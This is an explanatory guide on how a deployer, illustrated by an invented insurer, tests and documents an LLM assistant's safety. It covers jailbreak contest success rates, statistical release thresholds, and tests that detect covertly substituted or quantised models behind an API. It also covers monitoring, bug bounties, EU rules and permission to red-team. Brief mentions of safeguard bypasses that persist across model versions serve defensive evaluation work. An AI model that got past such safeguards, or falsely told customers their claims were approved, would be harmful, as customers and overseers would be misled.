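In its public contest that month, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break a range of models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. If attempts were independent, a 0.3% success rate would give a 50% chance of at least one success in about 230 attempts. In practice, skill matters a great deal, since about three-quarters of the participants never broke any model.

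A model could do perfectly on all these tests by refusing every request. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced a safety index on December 1 that accounts for this. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. It uses four public evaluations and a new one based on common attack techniques. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the provider's own service, but it runs open-weight models without a separate safety classifier. A deployer that adds its own filters to an open-weight model may therefore get a different score from the published one.

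None of these measurements covers the insurer's policy. Providers build safeguards against weapons and cyber attacks, so their filters aren't designed to block "your claim is approved", which is a proper sentence when an adjuster writes it. The insurer has to measure its own guardrails, and it can do this using the paired design. For every conversation in which a customer pushes for an approval that nobody has given, it could write a similar one in which an adjuster has approved the claim, and count how often the filter blocks each kind.

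## Stating the result and rechecking it when the model changes

The insurer's testers ran 3,000 conversations and found no failures. If they report only that, a manager who has to approve the release can't tell which model they tested, what counted as a failure, or whether anyone tried to attack the assistant. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, reviewed 74 publications and surveyed 128 practitioners to work out what an audit of an AI system's robustness needs. They write that a claim about robustness has to identify the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the standard for passing and the conditions of the test. Evidence from one set of conditions doesn't carry over to another, so a test with ordinary customers doesn't show how the assistant would behave under attack.

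Kaur provides a form with 22 entries, which a tester fills in once for each kind of harm and each model. Many are numbers, such as the count of independent trials, the number of failures, the correlation within groups of similar prompts, and the upper bound with and without an allowance for that correlation. Others describe the assumed attacker, the distance between test inputs and real ones, and how much the result changes when the wording changes. Developers already have most of this information when they finish a test, but they rarely publish it. In nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents gave the correlation.

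The form has no entries for the judge, the system prompt or the tools. A deployer should add these, along with the dated version of the model and its settings, and should describe the assumed attacker concretely. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* does this by estimating how much money an attacker would have to spend. The insurer might specify a logged-in customer with one contract, a week to spare and no knowledge of the system prompt.

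### How much evidence a release needs

A clean test lowers the odds that the assistant is unsafe, and the insurer has to decide how far they must fall before it releases the assistant. Kaur derives the answer from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let $L$ be the cost of releasing an unsafe assistant divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing is the cheaper choice on average when

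$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{results}) \times L \le P(\text{acceptable} \mid \text{results})$$

In other words, the odds that the assistant is unsafe must be at most $1/L$ after the test. Those odds are the odds before the test, $O_0$, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the clean result, $\Lambda_0$. The insurer should therefore release the assistant only if

$$\Lambda_0 \le \tau = \frac{1}{L\,O_0}$$

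Kaur's example is a regulator who starts with even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay, which makes $\tau$ 0.01. To show that a harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, the regulator needs a clean test of 915 prompts. If both rates are a hundred times lower, the regulator needs 92,097 prompts.

Suppose the insurer could accept false approvals in 0.02% of conversations, or 200 a month, but not in 0.2% (all the insurer's figures in this section are invented). It considers the two rates equally likely and a wrong release 20 times as bad as a delay, so $\tau$ is 0.05. Its 3,000 conversations are 300 real ones, each reworded ten ways. If we assume a correlation of 0.1 within each group of ten, the clean run has a likelihood ratio of about 0.02, which is below $\tau$.

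The rates matter as much as the costs. If the insurer had called 0.1% unacceptable instead of 0.2%, the same clean run would have had a ratio of 0.19 and fallen well short. A tester who picks the rates after seeing the results can make almost any test pass, so Kaur recommends publishing the decision rule in advance.

The cost ratio also depends on how quickly the insurer would notice a mistake. If better monitoring cut the ratio from 20 to 5, $\tau$ would rise to 0.2, and a likelihood ratio of 0.19 would be just low enough.

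### A claim that passes and a claim that fails

The insurer's short record might look like this:

| Entry | False approvals | Other customers' contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | At most 0.14% of conversations contain one | The assistant never reveals one |
| Model | Version dated 1 October, default settings | The same |
| Context | System prompt 12, three tools | The same |
| Policy | Only an adjuster may approve a claim | Customers see only their own contracts |
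| Judge | People read every reply | A program searches for planted details |
| Inputs | 300 conversations drawn at random from September's logs, ten versions of each | The same |
| Assumed attacker | None | None |
| Result | No failures in 3,000 conversations | The same |
| 95% upper bound | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| Rates compared | 0.2% and 0.02% | 0.001% and 0.0005% |
| Likelihood ratio needed | 0.05 | 0.009 |
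| Likelihood ratio achieved | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Not tested | Attacks; Vietnamese; the November price change | The same |
| Decision | Keep | Withdraw |

The claim about false approvals passes because it covers only what the insurer tested. It allows for up to 1,400 false approvals a month, and a manager who finds that number alarming has a reason to pay for a longer test.

The insurer has to withdraw the claim about contracts. No number of clean conversations can support the word "never". Even a much weaker claim would fail. The insurer considers a wrong release 1,000 times as bad as a delay here, because each leak exposes a stranger's private details. It puts the odds that the assistant is unsafe at 1 to 9, so $\tau$ is 0.009. The insurer would need about 940,000 independent conversations without a failure to reach that figure for a rate of 10 leaks a month.

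For harms this rare, Kaur recommends that the deployer state that clean results cannot settle the question and name the evidence it relies on instead. The insurer could cite the lookup tool's login check, which its engineers can verify in the code.

For an adaptive red-teaming campaign, the record also needs the team's success rates against models with planted faults and against acceptable models.

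### Checking which model is answering

The record applies to one version of the model, but an API returns only text under a model's name, which does not prove that this version produced it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, list reasons a provider might serve something else. A smaller model costs less to run, and so does a *quantised* copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A provider might also redirect requests to another model when its servers are busy.

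Simple checks of which model a provider is running don't work well. Cai and colleagues asked several open-weight models who they were, 500 times each. The models usually named their family and developer, but they stated their size or level of quantisation correctly less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling them they were Llama often changed the name they gave. Programs trained to tell a model's writing from that of its quantised copy were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Running a well-known benchmark is unreliable because a dishonest provider can recognise the questions and send only those to the real model.

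*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that uses ordinary questions, which a provider can't easily recognise as a test. The tester needs to run a genuine copy of the model locally.

1. Send 100 ordinary prompts to the API, once each. Give each prompt to the local copy 100 times.
2. Score every response. At each token, the local copy ranks its whole vocabulary from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the rank of the token that appeared. Responses made of unsurprising tokens get low scores.
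3. For each prompt, find where the API's score falls among the 100 local scores, as a fraction between 0 and 1. If 30 local responses score lower and none ties, the fraction is 0.3. The test breaks ties at random.
4. Check whether the 100 fractions are spread evenly. If the API serves the same model with the same settings, each fraction is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

For the last step, Zhu and colleagues sort the $n$ fractions from smallest to largest and compare the $k$-th one, $u_k$, with its place in a perfectly even spread, $(k-\tfrac{1}{2})/n$:

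$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(u_k - \frac{k-\tfrac{1}{2}}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

With four prompts, fractions of 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90 give a test statistic of 0.02. Fractions of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61, because the API's responses are consistently stranger than the local copy's. The tester reports a difference if a value at least this large would occur less than 5% of the time if the models were identical.

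Zhu and colleagues tried the test on three small open-weight models. They varied the share of requests that the altered version answered from none to all, and averaged the detection rate over that range:

| Hidden change | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| System prompt that encourages harmful answers | 86–90% |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 39–64% |
| Weights stored in 8 bits | 5–13% |

A test with a 5% false alarm rate reports a change 5% of the time even when nothing has changed, so this test was useless for detecting 8-bit copies of two of the three models. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model further on only 500 examples, the test detected the change within the first pass through them.

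### Allowing for honest differences in settings

The rank-based test assumes that the API and the local copy use the same settings. Honest providers often choose their own temperature, discourage repeated words or add a default system prompt, usually without documenting it. A strict test flags them as well as dishonest providers. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that changing the settings makes all the responses somewhat more or less surprising, while occasionally substituting another model adds a few very surprising ones.

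Their test also needs a local copy of the weights. For each response, the copy calculates how surprising every token was, $s_t$ (minus the logarithm of its probability), and how surprising a token at that position should be on average, $H_t$, with variance $\sigma_t^2$. All three depend on the temperature $T$. The score of a response is

$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

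A score of 3 means that the response is three standard deviations more surprising than the model's own writing at that temperature. The test then has three steps:

1. Collect one response to each of 200 prompts and choose the single temperature that brings the sum of the 200 scores closest to zero. This removes most of the shift due to the provider's settings.
2. Count the responses that still score above 3.
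3. Compare the count with a threshold. To set it, Mei and colleagues ran the local copy under 16 to 19 plausible configurations and found the count that honest batches exceed at most 5% of the time under each one. They used the highest of these counts, which was between 5 and 8 responses out of 200.

Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 endpoints whose providers appeared to be serving one of two open-weight models honestly, judging by the providers' documentation and a short check of how each endpoint responded to temperature. They analysed ten other endpoints separately because these used 4-bit weights, added a system prompt or ignored the temperature setting. Across the 26 endpoints, the false alarm rate was never above 6.9%, and it was below 1% for most. A deployer that ran the test every week on the worst endpoint would get three or four false alarms a year, so it should repeat the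 test with new prompts before accusing anyone.

The low false alarm rate depends on correctly guessing which settings honest providers use. When Mei and colleagues left out settings that discourage repetition, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint 27% of the time on short responses.

To measure detection, they mixed local responses from the claimed model with real API responses from a substitute. These are some of the detection rates when the substitute wrote 10% of the responses:

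| Claimed model and substitute | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B; its previous release, short responses | 33% | 62% |
| The same, long responses | 69% | 93% |
| The same release from the developer's own platform, long responses | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B; DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, long responses | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it; a cheaper model from the same family, short responses | 89% | 100% |

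With 200 requests, the test by Mei and colleagues had a detection rate of at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations they tried. Each run cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. Under the same range of honest settings, the rank-based test never detected the main 10% substitutions they tried it on. But their own test almost never detected the previous Qwen release from the developer's platform when responses were long, even when that release produced a quarter of them.

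A deployer wants to know about any change in the model's behaviour, honest or not, which is a different aim from catching a dishonest provider. In the earlier insurer example, the forbidden word "approved" is more than 50 times as likely at temperature 1 as at 0.5. If the provider raised the temperature from 0.5 to 1, false approvals could increase by the same factor, and API-TAIL would probably still pass the endpoint because it is designed to ignore such changes. The insurer would therefore prefer the stricter rank-based test.

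Mei and colleagues also tested substitution rates only up to 25%. If a provider replaced the model completely with a similar one, adjusting the temperature might hide some of the difference, so the rank-based test may again be better.

### What remains for closed models

The insurer's provider doesn't publish its weights, so neither test is available. The insurer can still compare the API with its own earlier output:

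| Check | Copy of the weights | What the API has to return |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-based uniformity test | needed | text |
| API-TAIL | needed | text |
| Comparison with saved responses | not needed | text |
| Tracking token probabilities | not needed | token probabilities |

On the day it fills in the record, the insurer can send 10 prompts 10 times each and save the responses. Later it sends the same prompts again and compares the similarity between the new and saved responses with the similarity within each set. To see whether a difference could be due to chance, a program repeatedly shuffles all the responses together, splits them into two sets and recalculates the difference.

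Zhu and colleagues compared their own test with this kind of comparison, called maximum mean discrepancy, using responses from a local copy as the reference. On average, maximum mean discrepancy detected hidden system prompts 75–82% of the time and 4-bit weights 21–63% of the time. It can also flag trivial differences. One provider's service left out the space at the start of each response, and the comparison flagged it every time until Zhu and colleagues put the space back.

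Comparing new responses with saved ones can show that the model has changed since the test, but not that the model tested was the one advertised. Token probabilities are more sensitive to changes, as Chauvin and colleagues' hourly tracking showed, but many APIs don't return them. Cai and colleagues suggest that providers run models on secure hardware that can prove which program produced a response, but this works only if providers adopt it.

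A closed provider can also allow outside evaluation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that four outside organisations had begun to evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. Their findings could help a deployer decide how far to trust the model in general, but won't show whether the insurer's API served the same version last Tuesday.

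None of these checks shows that rare failures are unchanged. Suppose an update makes the assistant falsely announce an approval in one more conversation per thousand, adding 1,000 false approvals a month. A check with 200 ordinary prompts has an 82% chance of including no such conversation, and a single odd response would not trigger an alarm. The insurer can use these checks to decide when to test again, but it has to rerun the 3,000 conversations on a new version to keep its 0.14% bound.

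### What should reopen the record

Owotogbe and colleagues point out that evidence goes stale when the data, the model or the conditions of use change. Their review of publications produced 43 requirements for an audit, and the practitioners' comments led them to add one more, about external components and suppliers. A deployer depends on such a supplier for the model itself, so its record needs a list of the events that reopen it:

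| Event | What the insurer does |
|---|---|
| New model version, or an alarm from a check for changes | Reruns every test in the record |
| New system prompt or tool | Reruns the tests for every claim it could affect |
| New language or type of customer | Adds it to the test plan and compares the new mix of traffic with the test |
| Incident | Adds the conversation to the catalogue and searches for variants |
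| Newly published flaw | Tries it on the assistant, then searches for variants |

Some of this work takes little effort. If the insurer adds Portuguese as a fifth language, four more conversations can pair it with every value of the other factors. The insurer's catalogue of old failure cases is also a good first test for any new version, because known flaws can persist in later models. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that a publicly known way around the safeguards of DeepSeek-V3.2 still worked, unchanged, on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

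Whether an incident disproves a claim depends on whether the claim allows for any incidents. One false approval is consistent with a rate of 0.14%, so a claim of that rate can stand while the insurer investigates. But if the assistant reveals one stranger's contract, any claim that this cannot happen is false.

### Monitoring and reports from outsiders

The insurer can watch for gradual changes by having people read 500 randomly chosen live conversations a month, which takes about 17 hours. If the true rate of false approvals were 0.14%, a sample that size would contain three or more only about 3% of the time, so the insurer could decide in advance to withdraw its claim if reviewers find three or more. Six months without a false approval would provide 3,000 conversations and lower the bound to 0.1%, but only if the assistant and its customers stayed much the same.

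Providers monitor their models too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring as one of the company's protections against misuse and misaligned behaviour after release. But the provider is unlikely to notice a false approval in one insurer's chat window, so the insurer still has to look for its own failures.

A *bug bounty* pays outsiders who report a flaw. It suits the insurer's refund tool because a report can include a conversation that someone else can repeat. If the tool's limits allow a fraudster with 20 contracts to take at most $1,000 a month, a reward of a few thousand dollars might make reporting the flaw more attractive than exploiting it. The insurer should give participants invented customers to attack and promise not to sue those who keep to the rules. It can't conclude much from a month without reports, since perhaps nobody skilled was looking. Planting a flaw and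 timing how long it takes someone to report it would help the insurer judge how strong that evidence is.

Once someone finds a flaw, other deployers of the same model need to know about it. According to Struppek and colleagues, FAR.AI's policy is to report fixable flaws to the developer and to share unfixed or unfixable ones with the wider community. Public databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the case studies in ATLAS, collect some reports. The insurer should search them regularly for its model and its kind of product. Finding no entries is weak evidence of safety, because deployers have commercial reasons to keep quiet and an entry may omit the model version or the details needed to reproduce the flaw.

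### What providers must tell deployers

Under EU law, the European Commission's *Article 53*, in the version of 27 July 2026, requires providers of general-purpose models to give information about them to firms that intend to build them into their own systems. The insurer would probably be such a firm. The information must be up to date and give the firm "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, although the provider can protect its trade secrets. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

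The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters, licence and maximum input size, and the type and origin of its training data. It does not list known flaws or test results. A provider must document its evaluation results, but it must give that document to the authorities on request, not to the insurer. The insurer can argue that a serious known flaw is one of the model's "limitations", but it would be safer for its contract to require the provider to report new versions, security incidents and flaws that affect the insurer's tools.

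According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement of the Act's applicable rules began in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act. Rules for many high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028.

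*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that from December 2027, certain deployers of high-risk systems will have to assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it, and update the assessment when relevant elements change. The insurer needs legal advice on whether its assistant counts as high-risk. Uuk also reports that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents they had, where the EU was affected, and what they changed in response. Those answers go to the Commission, and a deployer may never see them.

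### Permission to test

Attacking a model through an API means attacking a service that another company runs, so the insurer needs to know what its provider allows. It can check the provider's acceptable use policy, which is part of the information that Annex XII requires providers to supply. The policy may forbid attempts to get around safeguards, even by a paying customer with good intentions. A provider that sees thousands of attack messages may also suspend the account, which would take the live assistant offline if it uses the same account.

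Many countries also make unauthorised access to computer systems a crime, and permission to send prompts does not cover probing the provider's servers or reaching other customers' data. Replaying real conversations may also breach privacy law, because they contain personal details.

The insurer should ask the provider for written permission that describes the planned attacks, the dates and the accounts. It can then run the attacks from a separate account, against a copy of the assistant with invented customers and a refund tool that pays no money. If the provider refuses permission for some attacks, the insurer should list them in the record under "not tested".
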